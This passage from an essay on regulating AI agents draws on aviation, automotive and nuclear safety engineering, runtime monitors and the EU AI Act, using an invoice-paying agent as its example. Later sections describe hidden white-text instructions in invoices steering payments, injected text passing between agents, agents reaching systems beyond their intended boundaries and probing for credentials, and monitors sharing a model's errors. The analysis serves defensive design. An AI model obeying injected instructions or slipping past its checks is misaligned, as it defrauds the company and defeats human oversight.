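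This would help designers of new reactor types, for which some criteria make little sense. It would also replace a fixed rule with more case-by-case judgements, which need experienced reviewers. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell warned that the agency was losing its most senior staff. A new AI regulator would probably have even fewer people who can judge whether an unusual design is as safe as the standard one, which is a reason to start with fixed rules where possible.

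### Partitions in aircraft computers

Older aircraft often had a separate computer for each function, so a fault in one could not easily reach another. Modern aircraft run many functions on shared computers to save weight and wiring, so software and the processor's memory protection have to keep the functions separate.

ARINC 653, an industry standard for aircraft operating systems, divides a computer into partitions. Each partition has its own area of memory, and the hardware blocks any attempt to write outside it. Each also has fixed slots of processor time in a repeating schedule. In a 100-millisecond schedule, the maintenance log might have 10 milliseconds and the flight display 40. If the logging program gets stuck in a loop, the operating system stops it at the end of its slot and the display still runs on time. Partitions exchange messages only through ports that the system's integrator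 has set up in a configuration table, which also fixes the maximum message length.

The binding rule, 14 CFR 25.1309, is more general. It requires a catastrophic failure condition on a large aircraft to be extremely improbable, and since a 2024 amendment it has expressly required that no single failure can cause one. On the Boeing 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could cause software to push the nose down repeatedly. DO-297, published in 2005 by the standards body RTCA, describes how to develop and approve shared computers of this kind, including how a supplier can gain acceptance for a module that several aircraft will use. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises DO-297 as an acceptable means of compliance. ARINC 653 is voluntary, so a manufacturer may separate functions in some other way if it can show that the separation works.

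An assessor can check a partitioned computer by comparing the configuration table with the design and by running a deliberately faulty program in one partition to see whether it disturbs the others. Finding every resource the partitions share is harder. On a multicore processor, a program that stays within its own memory and time slots may still slow down another by using the same cache or memory bus. The FAA published separate guidance on these "interference channels" in 2024.

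A partition also does not stop wrong data in the correct format. If one program sends an altitude that is 1,000 feet too high through an approved port, the operating system will deliver it. The payment interface in the example agent also does not stop wrong data if the format is correct.

### Freedom from interference in cars

Under ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, two elements have *freedom from interference* if a failure in one cannot spread to the other and violate a safety requirement. The standard grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the most demanding. If a grade D braking function shares a chip with an entertainment system, the manufacturer must either show freedom from interference or develop the entertainment software to grade D. Developing it to grade D is usually far too expensive, so manufacturers have a strong commercial reason to isolate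 the two systems from each other.

The standard covers interference through timing, memory and information exchange. A message can arrive late, twice, out of order or with altered contents, or come from the wrong sender. Engineers usually add a counter and a checksum to each message and set a deadline for its arrival. An assessor can then inject each type of fault and check whether the receiving component detects it.

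Freedom from interference is a weaker requirement than independence. It rules out cascading failures, in which one element causes another to fail. But two elements that never affect each other may still fail together because they contain the same design error. ISO 26262 requires manufacturers to rule out both kinds of failure before they claim that two elements are independent.

ISO 26262 is voluntary in the United States. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which do not incorporate it, and no government inspector has to approve the design before sale. UN vehicle regulations give ISO 26262 more official weight. Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the manufacturer to document its safety analysis and the assessors to be competent in ISO 26262. At its highest grade, ISO 26262 itself calls for an assessment by someone independent of the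 department that releases the product.

### Interface contracts

The rules on separation limit how components can harm one another, but components also have to work together. Engineers use *interface contracts* for this. Under a contract with assumption *A* and guarantee *G*, a component will satisfy *G* as long as its surroundings satisfy *A*. The contract guarantees nothing if the surroundings violate *A*.

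Take two components with contracts (*A*₁, *G*₁) and (*A*₂, *G*₂), and let *E* stand for what is known about everything else around them. They are compatible if both of these hold:

*E* and *G*₁ together imply *A*₂

*E* and *G*₂ together imply *A*₁

To see why both are necessary, suppose *G*₁ allows some message that *A*₂ excludes. The first component can then send that message without breaking its contract. If it does, the second component's assumptions no longer hold, so its guarantee no longer applies. The pair may still work, but an assessor can't work out its behaviour from the contracts and so has no basis for saying that it will.

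Even when both conditions hold, the reasoning may look circular, because each component behaves correctly only if the other does. Engineers avoid this circularity by reasoning one step at a time. If the system starts in a state that satisfies both assumptions, and each component's next output depends only on what it has already received, then correct behaviour up to one step ensures correct behaviour at the next.

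The example agent shows how two sound components can fail together. Suppose the checker guarantees that every approved payment reaches the payment tool *at least* once, so it resends the instruction if it receives no acknowledgement. The payment tool treats every instruction as a new payment. If an acknowledgement is lost, the checker repeats the instruction and the supplier receives €2,400 instead of €1,200. Both components meet their contracts, and testing each one alone would not reveal the problem. A unique number on each payment would solve it by letting the tool ignore repeats.

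NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a mismatch of this kind. One program produced thruster data in pound-force seconds, while the navigation software expected newton-seconds, so the values were wrong by a factor of about 4.4. The written interface specification required newton-seconds, but the team had not properly checked the program's output against it. A law that required written contracts would therefore also have to require tests at the interface. An inspector could ask for the list of assumptions, the guarantee that meets each one and the test that confirms it.

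### How shared causes undo redundancy

Single-failure rules encourage designers to add channels, and the benefit of an extra channel depends on how independent it is. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 10,000 demands, so that *p* = 10⁻⁴. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail on the same demand is

*p*² = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

or once in 100 million demands. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. Reliability engineers call this fraction *β*. The joint probability becomes

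*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]² = 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

That is about five in a million, about 500 times higher than the estimate based on independence. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a third channel hardly helps if the same cause would disable it too, because the *βp* term does not change. Reducing the shared fraction from 5% to 1% would make the system about five times less likely to fail.

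*β* is hard to measure for a new system because joint failures are rare. Assessors therefore look for possible shared causes, such as a common power supply, the same room, the same software or a maintenance team that makes the same mistake on every channel. Criterion 22 calls for diversity in design and operating principles "to the extent practical", so that one design error is less likely to defeat all the channels. The NRC's current policy for digital systems also allows measures other than diversity if the applicant can justify them.

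Diversity works less well for software than one might expect. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but several of them failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different students made equivalent mistakes on parts of the problem that were hard for everyone. Language models trained on similar data may also share errors. A firm that multiplies two failure rates should have to show why the failures are independent, because the multiplication may account for most of the safety it claims.

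The introduction to the General Design Criteria lists the systematic, simultaneous failure of redundant parts among the matters that do not yet have suitably defined specific requirements. Applicants must still consider such failures.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. The standard account is Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

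The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times stronger, because the beam first had to pass through a metal target and a filter. The strong beam put the patient in great danger if the target was not in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied for protection on the same software that controlled the machine.

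At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software missed the correction because it was still setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. The patient received a dose perhaps a hundred times larger than intended. A later accident in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The software checked the machine's position only when a one-byte variable was not zero, and it added one to the variable on each pass. On every 256th pass the variable returned to zero, and the software skipped the check.

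The Therac-20 had the same software error that caused the Tyler accidents, but there the error blew fuses and injured no one, because the machine's hardware protection worked independently of the software. Accidents rarely allow a comparison this close to a controlled one, and this one strongly supports separating protection from control.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis had not revealed the danger. It left out software errors and gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without a convincing justification. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on a single bug or missing interlock. AECL was also slow to investigate complaints, and operators had become used to frequent error messages that explained very little. AECL's later corrections included an independent hardware circuit to shut off the beam.

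### What the connection rules assume

All these rules depend on engineers knowing how components fail. A single-failure analysis starts from a list of possible failures, and the Therac-25 study shows the harm that can follow when the list omits an important one. Engineers have recorded for decades how valves stick and sensors drift. But a language model may show no fault when it proposes a fraudulent payment, and no loss of power or connection occurs to trigger a fail-safe response.

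The rules also work best when messages have fixed types and limits. A port in a partitioned computer accepts messages up to a set length. In the NRC's draft guide, the standard's term "predictable and repeatable" means that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. The example agent can meet the condition on message format between the model and the checker, but not where invoices enter the system, because an invoice may contain any text, including instructions aimed at the model.

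Finally, a failure analysis assumes that a component will not search for a way around its restrictions. A pressure sensor may send a wrong reading, but it will not look for another cable. A model with access to a command shell could try many routes while doing an ordinary task, and one of them might lead to a stored copy of the bank credentials. Nuclear rules do cover deliberate interference, which is one reason for the hardware that sends data only one way. But the NRC developed those rules with human intruders in mind, not a control system that might itself look for a way past the protection.

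## Regulating the connections around a learned component

A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks another component's outputs during operation and blocks or replaces those outside set limits. It can give some protection even when nobody knows all the ways a learned component might fail. The permission checker in the example agent is a runtime monitor. Its designer has to know which payments are unacceptable, but not why the model might propose one.

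### How a runtime monitor works

Engineers call the standard design *Simplex*. An unverified, high-performance component runs the system, and a simpler, verified component takes over when the system approaches the limit of safe operation. *GURU* (2026) applies the design to groups of AI agents and credits it to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha.

The F-16 fighter has a monitor of this kind. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight in May 2016 on which a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its collision-avoidance system then detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The unverified component in this case was the pilot, but the system's response did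 not depend on why the aircraft was diving, so it could have responded in the same way if a neural network had been flying.

At each step, the unverified component proposes an action. The monitor uses the system's current state to predict whether the system would remain safe after that action. If so, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise, a backup controller takes over. The designer also has to decide when the unverified component gets control back, which could be as soon as the system is safe again or only after a further condition is met, such as a person's approval.

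"Safe" has to mean more than that no accident has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but it will. If *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* is the car's speed and *a* is its maximum deceleration, the car can stop in time only if

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

With 20 metres left and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed is √(2 × 8 × 20), which is about 18 metres per second or 64 km/h. The monitor has to brake before the car passes that limit. It also has to use the right deceleration, because a monitor set for dry-road braking would let the car hit the wall on a wet road.

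The monitor appeals to regulators mainly because its correctness does not depend on the component it watches. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not need to verify the monitor again when they change the primary controller. The example agent's provider could therefore replace the language model without analyzing the checker again. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a monitor adds to confidence in a system but does not make up for a lack of confidence in the primary controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly treats monitors as a complement to testing and proof, for use where nobody can verify the whole learned system.

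Simplex normally needs a backup that engineers have verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that requirement with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the design provably prevented collisions. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extends the method to systems with several components by enforcing each component's interface contract while the system runs. An uncertified controller can then operate inside a component without breaking the guarantee that other components rely on.

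### The aviation standard

Aviation has a written standard for this architecture, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). It offers monitoring during operation as an alternative to design-stage assurance for functions too complex to assure in the usual way, and for commercial products that ASTM describes as not developed to traditional aerospace standards. ASTM still requires the monitoring components themselves to meet design assurance.

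F3269 does not depend on how the complex function works. In *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), engineers at the aerospace supplier Collins Aerospace treated a learned component as the complex function. They accepted that the component might still behave unexpectedly and relied on the architecture to keep this from affecting safety.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* is voluntary. Its first edition (2017) envisaged that applicants would use it as a means of compliance when they sought approval from an aviation authority. An AI regulator could use a similar standard in the same way, by requiring less evidence about a model when a fully assured monitor limits what the model can do.

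### Limits for an agent that pays invoices

The checker can enforce a maximum amount, a list of payees and a maximum rate of payment. Suppose the limits are €5,000 per payment and €20,000 in any 24 hours. The checker can read the amount and the payee from the proposal, but it needs its own record of earlier payments to enforce the rate. Without that record, the model could send out €25,000 in one day by proposing five payments of €5,000.

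Something like the car's stopping distance applies here too. Suppose the company has €60,000 in its account, €12,000 of payments on their way out and a payroll of €45,000 due on Friday. If no money is due in before then, a new payment *x* is safe only if

60,000 − 12,000 − *x* ≥ 45,000

so *x* can be at most €3,000. A €4,000 invoice is under the limit for a single payment and leaves the account in credit, but the company would then be unable to pay its staff in full.

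The fallback is to hold the payment and ask a person. This is much easier than providing a fallback for an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air, but the company may owe interest on a late payment or lose a supplier. Stopping some other systems, such as a ventilator, is dangerous, so a law that required every AI system to stop when in doubt would be wrong for some of the systems where safety matters most.

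A checker can confirm that every field in a proposal is within its limit and still pass a fraudulent invoice, such as an approved supplier's bill for €1,200 of goods that never arrived. The company can reduce this risk by requiring a matching purchase order and delivery record, as accounts departments often do, but the check is then only as reliable as the person who recorded the delivery. It works less well for services such as 40 hours of a consultant's advice, because there are no goods to receive. A law can require the matching records, but it cannot enable the checker to recognise dishonesty.

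### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires functions in high-risk systems that a developer has to build somewhere, though it does not describe them as monitors and fallbacks. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an unofficial consolidated text, contains the current wording.

Article 12 requires systems to be able to log events that are relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications and to monitoring the system in use. Article 19 generally requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, must specifically record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

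Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that halts it "in a safe state". In a payment system, that would presumably rule out a stop control that leaves people unsure which payments the bank has received. For remote biometric identification, the article requires something close to an engineer's interlock. The *deployer*, the organisation using the system, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive the second confirmation in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

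Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Systems must be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, and providers must, where appropriate, address inputs designed to make a model err. An invoice with hidden instructions seems to be such an input. Robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", including backup or fail-safe plans, so redundancy is optional.

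The Act does not specify where these functions must be located. Article 14 lets the provider build oversight into the system, specify measures for the deployer to implement, or combine the two. Articles 12, 14 and 15 do not expressly require the stop control to be separate from the model, or the log to be inaccessible to it. The US nuclear rules require this kind of separation between a reactor's control and protection systems. An AI provider could let the model write its own log, or rely on an instruction that tells the model to halt when asked. An authority might well conclude that people cannot effectively oversee such a system, but it would be relying on a general duty rather than an express requirement for separation.

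This flexibility is defensible because high-risk systems range from software that marks exams to components of power grids, and no single layout would suit them all. The law could still set a minimum rule for all of them, such as requiring the log and the stop control to keep working when the model malfunctions. An inspector could test this by disabling the model or feeding it nonsense.

### Turning a legal duty into a runtime check

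In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) proposes that the developer write each legal duty as a constraint that states its legal source, the test to apply, when software applies it, and what happens if an action fails. A hard constraint blocks the failing action, a soft constraint allows it with a penalty, and an escalation constraint passes the decision to a person. Software can run the tests before, during or after an action, and a separate router sends escalated cases to people.

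Besanson's worked example turns "effective oversight" in Article 14 into a rule for a purchasing system. The software suspends any order of €50,000 or more until a manager decides, and refuses it if no answer arrives within 600 seconds. The company chooses both numbers with its lawyers, and Besanson accepts that this step from legal text to a test is open to dispute. If a court later decided that €50,000 was too high, the log would accurately record that the software had followed the wrong rule.

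Besanson also ranks the places where a constraint could be placed. Instructions in the model's prompt are the weakest because the model may not follow them. Code that coordinates the agent is stronger, but the agent may bypass it. A tool that refuses forbidden actions is stronger still, and the strongest controls, such as network rules, are outside the agent's process. SARC does not allow a hard constraint to exist only in the prompt. The AI Act has no provision of this sort.

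Penalising violations in training is no substitute for a hard constraint. Suppose an action brings reward *G* if it goes well and penalty *M* if it breaks the rule, which happens with probability *ε*. Doing nothing brings zero. A model that maximises expected reward will still take the action whenever

(1 − *ε*)*G* − *εM* > 0, or equivalently *ε* < *G*/(*G* + *M*)

With *G* = 1 and *M* = 999, it accepts any risk of violation below one in 1,000. A larger penalty lowers this threshold, but never to zero.

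Besanson tested the design on a simulated purchasing agent that placed 1,000 orders in each of 50 runs. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, first-time suppliers needed review, and the agent was supposed to slow down once its 24-hour spending reached €475,000. The simulation rewarded the agent for spending as much as possible, which gave it a reason to break all three rules. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

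| Method | Large orders without approval | New suppliers without review | Orders over the spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 132.3 | 949.8 |
| Filter on the model's text | 19.4 | 132.7 | 947.4 |
| Fixed workflow rules | 0 | 129.0 | 935.6 |
| General policy engine | 0 | 0 | 937.1 |
| SARC | 0 | 0 | 98.8 |

The results support checking before an action, but they are weak evidence for SARC in particular. Two simpler methods also stopped every large order. SARC did better on the spending limit because Besanson had programmed it, but not the policy engine, to slow the agent down. Besanson acknowledges this and expects a policy engine with the same response to do about as well.

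In a further test, the check missed 10% of violations and enforcement failed 5% of the time, and an average of 3.66 large orders got through. The chance that at least one safeguard fails is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145, and 14.5% of 26.8 is about 3.9. The difference from 3.66 is within the simulation's margin of error, so the test mostly confirms what its assumptions imply. A regulator cannot learn from it how often real checks fail, and an attacker would look for the cases that the check misses.

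Besanson's treatment of human oversight is more useful to a legislator. In the simulation, two reviewers handle escalated orders and take an average of *s* = 6 minutes each. If they are busy for a fraction *ρ* of their time and orders arrive at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of

*W* = *sρ*² / (1 − *ρ*²)

At the simulated workload, where *ρ* is 0.42, the wait is about 1.3 minutes. If the number of escalations doubles, *ρ* becomes 0.84 and the wait rises to about 14 minutes, which is longer than the 600 seconds allowed in the Article 14 example. The software would then refuse many orders that nobody had looked at, or approve them if the company had chosen the opposite default. An inspector checking whether oversight is effective should therefore ask for the waiting times as well as the design.

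### Standards for agent interfaces

Connections are easier to write rules for and to inspect when different suppliers' components connect in the same way. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. Its aims, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), are industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that identity and authorisation were a key focus, including how systems authenticate an agent, limit its permissions and log its activity. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper on identity and authorisation by 2 April. Any resulting standards would be voluntary.

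Industry already has common protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. Goujon (2026) notes in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* that no single AI developer now controls either protocol. MCP has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation since December 2025, and the Linux Foundation governs A2A. A shared protocol gives an inspector one message format to learn, but it doesn't determine which messages are acceptable, so the example agent could use MCP to pay either a supplier or a fraudster.

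Goujon would add an authorisation rule that lets a model propose an action but requires a separate layer to approve it before it takes effect. The rule guarantees that only approved actions take effect if a correct enforcement point covers every route, nobody has compromised the keys and the system executes exactly the action that was approved. The last condition is easy to overlook. For example, if the checker approves a payment to supplier 417 and someone then changes that supplier's account number before the payment tool looks it up, the money goes to the wrong account even though the approval was valid. Goujon's proposal is conceptual, and he reports no measurements of it.

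### Instructions hidden in data

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers addressed by sending commands and values separately, so that a customer's name could not act as a command. Text given to a language model, such as an invoice, has no equivalent protection. If the invoice contains the words "pay this immediately", the model has to interpret them as either a fact about the invoice or an order to follow.

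A typed interface, which accepts only declared fields, limits the damage but does not solve the problem. Suppose an approved supplier adds a hidden line, in white type, asking for €4,900 today and €4,900 tomorrow. If the model complies, the checker receives a valid supplier number, amount and currency. The hidden line never reaches the checker, but it still determines the payment. The rate limit caps the loss at €20,000 a day until someone notices. One-way data links, which help protect nuclear systems, would not help here because the hostile text travels in the permitted direction.

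Hidden instructions can also pass from one agent to another. Besanson describes an agent that repeats a document's hidden instructions in a summary, and a second agent that then follows them. As a defence, he proposes a gateway that labels all outside text with its source, and software that blocks or escalates any high-stakes action that relies on untrusted text. This could work for a system that mostly uses internal documents. But the example agent's invoices all come from outside, so the company would have to trust some outside sources or send every payment to a person. Besanson did not test SARC against hidden instructions.

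### Monitors that share the model's errors

A second language model might assess things that the checker cannot, such as whether an invoice resembles the supplier's earlier ones. OpenAI's experiments on monitoring written reasoning suggest that learned monitors can be useful. A learned monitor's value as a safeguard depends on how often it fails on the same cases as the model it monitors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence, comparing several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

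A monitor that works out its own answer and raises an alarm when the model's answer differs will miss an error if it makes the same one. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the monitor misses 1.8 times as many errors as it would if their wrong answers on those questions were random.

A law requiring the monitor to come from a different company would probably help only a little. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed more often by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when their developers and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection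 between the models.

Adding more models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

Exam questions are an imperfect guide to monitoring because they present every model with the same tempting wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also measured how often models agree when both are wrong, but a safety case depends on how often both are wrong, since that determines how much of the benefit of redundancy a common cause removes. A regulator could require the provider to measure this directly by giving the model and its monitor the same set of fraudulent invoices and reporting how many both missed.

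Besanson would avoid language models in runtime checks where possible, because they are slow and bring back the unpredictability that the check is supposed to limit. A reasonable compromise is to let a learned monitor refuse payments but never release one that the conventional checker has blocked. Its mistakes could still delay a good payment.

### When the declared boundary is not the real one

All these controls work only if the agent has no other way to act. OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that agents believed to be isolated had reached systems outside their intended boundaries. SARC requires every action to pass through an enforcement point, and an auditor is supposed to confirm this from a map of the possible routes. But if the provider draws the map, it will show only the routes the provider knows about. Besanson says that SARC's record of zero violations depends on there being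 no way around the checks.

A legal rule should therefore require evidence about the boundary as it was actually built. The provider could list every component that holds the bank credentials, block all network connections except the few that the agent needs, and have an independent tester try to reach the bank with the same access the model has. Reaching the bank would show that the boundary has failed, but a failed attempt would be less conclusive evidence that it works, particularly once agents are better than human testers at finding a way out.

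## Writing a specification for a learned component

The permission checker limits what the example agent's language model can do, but someone still has to state what the model should do. Otherwise nobody can tell whether an output is a fault. A *specification* describes a component's inputs, outputs and behaviour precisely enough for engineers to build it and others to check it. Aviation has some of the strictest rules for writing specifications, and they show what a learned component lacks.

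### From a requirement to a line of code

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which RTCA published in December 2011 and aviation authorities accept as a means of compliance. It grades software by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. Level A, the most critical grade, has 71 objectives by Holloway's count in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, while Level E has none.

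Engineers derive high-level software requirements from the requirements for the whole system. For more critical software, they refine these into low-level requirements. Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* describes low-level requirements as detailed enough for programmers to write code directly from them. Engineers then write and test the code. The table follows two requirements for the example agent through these steps.

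| Step | Permission checker | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | The agent shall not pay more than €5,000 at once | The agent shall pay the amount the supplier is owed |
| High-level requirement | The checker shall refuse any proposal above the limit | The model shall propose the total due on any invoice |
| Low-level requirement | If the amount in cents exceeds 500,000, return "refuse" | None |
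| Implementation | A line of code that makes the comparison | Billions of weights |
| Test | The checker passes €5,000.00 and refuses €5,000.01 | A sample of invoices with known totals |

Engineers trace these links down to confirm that some code implements each requirement, and up to confirm that each line of code fulfills a requirement. When tracing up, a reviewer would notice a line that exempted one supplier from the limit. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule for the agency's own projects, also requires managers to trace software requirements to system hazards.

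None of this proves the requirements are right. Holloway finds that DO-178C depends on an unstated assumption that correct software is safe enough if a separate safety process has produced adequate requirements. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the software that pushed the nose down largely did what its requirements specified.

### Where the chain breaks

The first difficulty is writing the high-level requirement. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, give the example of software that finds a runway in a camera image. No text can describe every way a runway might look in all weather and light, so developers collect millions of images and rely on training to supply what the text leaves out. Even a requirement that seems more precise, such as "the total due on any invoice", can be ambiguous. An invoice may show a discount for early payment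 and an unpaid balance from last month, and the requirement does not specify whether to include them.

Tracing down from the requirements fails completely at the next step. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that a network has no low-level design to trace, because its "source code" is the training process and the weights, and the requirements document specifies neither. Tracing up also fails, because a reviewer cannot pick out the weights that have no requirement behind them, so the check no longer finds functions that nobody asked for.

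Another objection in the same paper is that a network may give different outputs for the same input. This seems a smaller problem, because a developer can make the output largely repeatable by fixing the weights and having the model always choose its most probable next word.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), acknowledges that refining requirements may not be enough to fully describe a learned system's behaviour. It suggests that authorities ask about the system's intended function, operating conditions and data, and is developing a process called learning assurance to organise the evidence. Developers and researchers have several substitutes for the missing requirements, but each leaves something unspecified.

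### The conditions of use

An *operational design domain* states the conditions under which a provider has assessed a system and intends it to work. For the language model, it might read: "The model reads PDF invoices of up to ten pages, in English, French or German, in euros, from suppliers on the approved list. It does not read credit notes or payment reminders."

The company can learn from this when it may use the model, but not what the model should do with an invoice that qualifies. It also covers only the conditions its writers thought of. Even ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, and the provider may have examples of only a few dozen.

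Some conditions are easy to enforce. A program can count pages and reject a Spanish invoice before the model reads it. "The invoice is genuine" would be a more valuable condition, but checking it would require the company to detect fraud reliably, which it cannot yet do. A regulator should be wary of conditions that nobody can check while the system is running, because they may mainly let the provider blame the user after an accident.

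### Requirements on the data

A provider can also specify the data from which the model learns. Vidot and colleagues list qualities to measure, including the accuracy of the data, their relevance to the task and the reliability of their source. The data also have to represent the operational design domain. A clause for the example agent might be: "The fine-tuning data shall include at least 20,000 invoices from the past two years, with at least 500 in each language. Two people shall independently label the payee and amount on each invoice." (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a task.)

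An inspector can verify this clause without understanding the model, but the clause does not determine what the model learns. Suppose the total appears at the bottom right of every invoice in the data. The model could fit that data perfectly by learning to look for the words "total due" or by learning to copy whatever number is at the bottom right.

The clause also covers only part of the training. The invoice company probably bought a model that another firm had already trained on a large collection of text, and the company may know very little about what that text contained.

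### An error rate

A statistical specification limits how often the model may be wrong on a stated distribution, which means a stated population of cases and how common each kind is. Let *P* be the distribution, *x* an invoice, *y* the correct proposal and *f*(*x*) the model's proposal. If the loss *ℓ* is 1 for a wrong proposal and 0 for a correct one, the error rate is the average loss:

*R*(*f*) = E[*ℓ*(*f*(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *P*

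The clause might read, "The model shall propose the wrong payee or amount on no more than 1 in 1,000 invoices drawn at random from those the company receives within the operational design domain." The number of test invoices needed to check this would have to be worked out separately.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat such a test score as a contract about average performance on future cases from the same distribution. An average can conceal a serious weakness. Suppose 98% of invoices are routine and the model gets one in 2,000 of them wrong, while the other 2% announce new bank details and it gets one in 40 of those wrong. The overall rate is

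0.98 × 0.0005 + 0.02 × 0.025 = 0.00099

which just meets the target. If a fraudster's campaign raises the share of invoices with new bank details to 10%, the rate becomes 0.00295, almost three times the limit, although nobody has changed the model. A separate limit for these invoices would help, but fraudsters don't draw their invoices at random from any distribution.

### Changes that should not matter

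A *local robustness* property requires the output to stay the same when the input changes slightly. For an image *x*, the usual version is

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

where the distance on the left is the largest change to any single pixel and *ε* is the limit on it. Mathematical tools can sometimes prove this for every possible *x*′, which no finite set of tests could do.

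The proof applies only near the chosen image. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) found that verified regions around the training images of handwritten digits covered none of the test images. The regions have to be small because an altered image that fools the network may be much closer to a training image than a new, unaltered image is. *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (2020) found that robustness also varies widely from image to image. For about 20% of test images, the networks correctly classified fewer than half of the slightly altered copies. Robustness on some images therefore gives limited assurance about others.

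Geng and colleagues propose a specification based on the network's internal activity. They record which artificial neurons are active for most images of a digit, then prove that any input producing the same pattern receives that digit's label. This specification covered up to 84% of the test images. But the pattern comes from the trained network, so it describes what the network has learned, which may differ from what it was meant to learn.

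Robustness is harder to define for text because text has no obvious measure of a small change. Altering one digit turns €1,200 into €7,200, and the model should respond to that. A useful clause has to name the changes: "A different font, logo or order of items shall not alter the proposal. A different total due shall alter the proposed amount to match." A model could satisfy the first sentence by making the same mistake every time. The second sentence rules out some of those mistakes, but neither covers a change that the clause doesn't name.

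### Forbidden outputs

The simplest specification lists outputs that are always wrong: "The model shall never propose a supplier number that is not on the approved list, an amount of zero or less, or an invoice number that the company has already paid." A program can check every proposal against these rules, so the provider does not have to estimate how often the model breaks them. The rules do not specify which of the permitted outputs is correct, so a model that never proposed any payment would satisfy them.

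Older software can sometimes narrow the choice of specification. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) describes a method that derives a network's permitted outputs from existing algorithms for the same task. For example, if three conventional invoice readers agree on a total, the specification could require the model to give the same total. The method would probably be least useful on unusual layouts, where the older programs disagree and the company most needs the model.

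### Models that pass the same test

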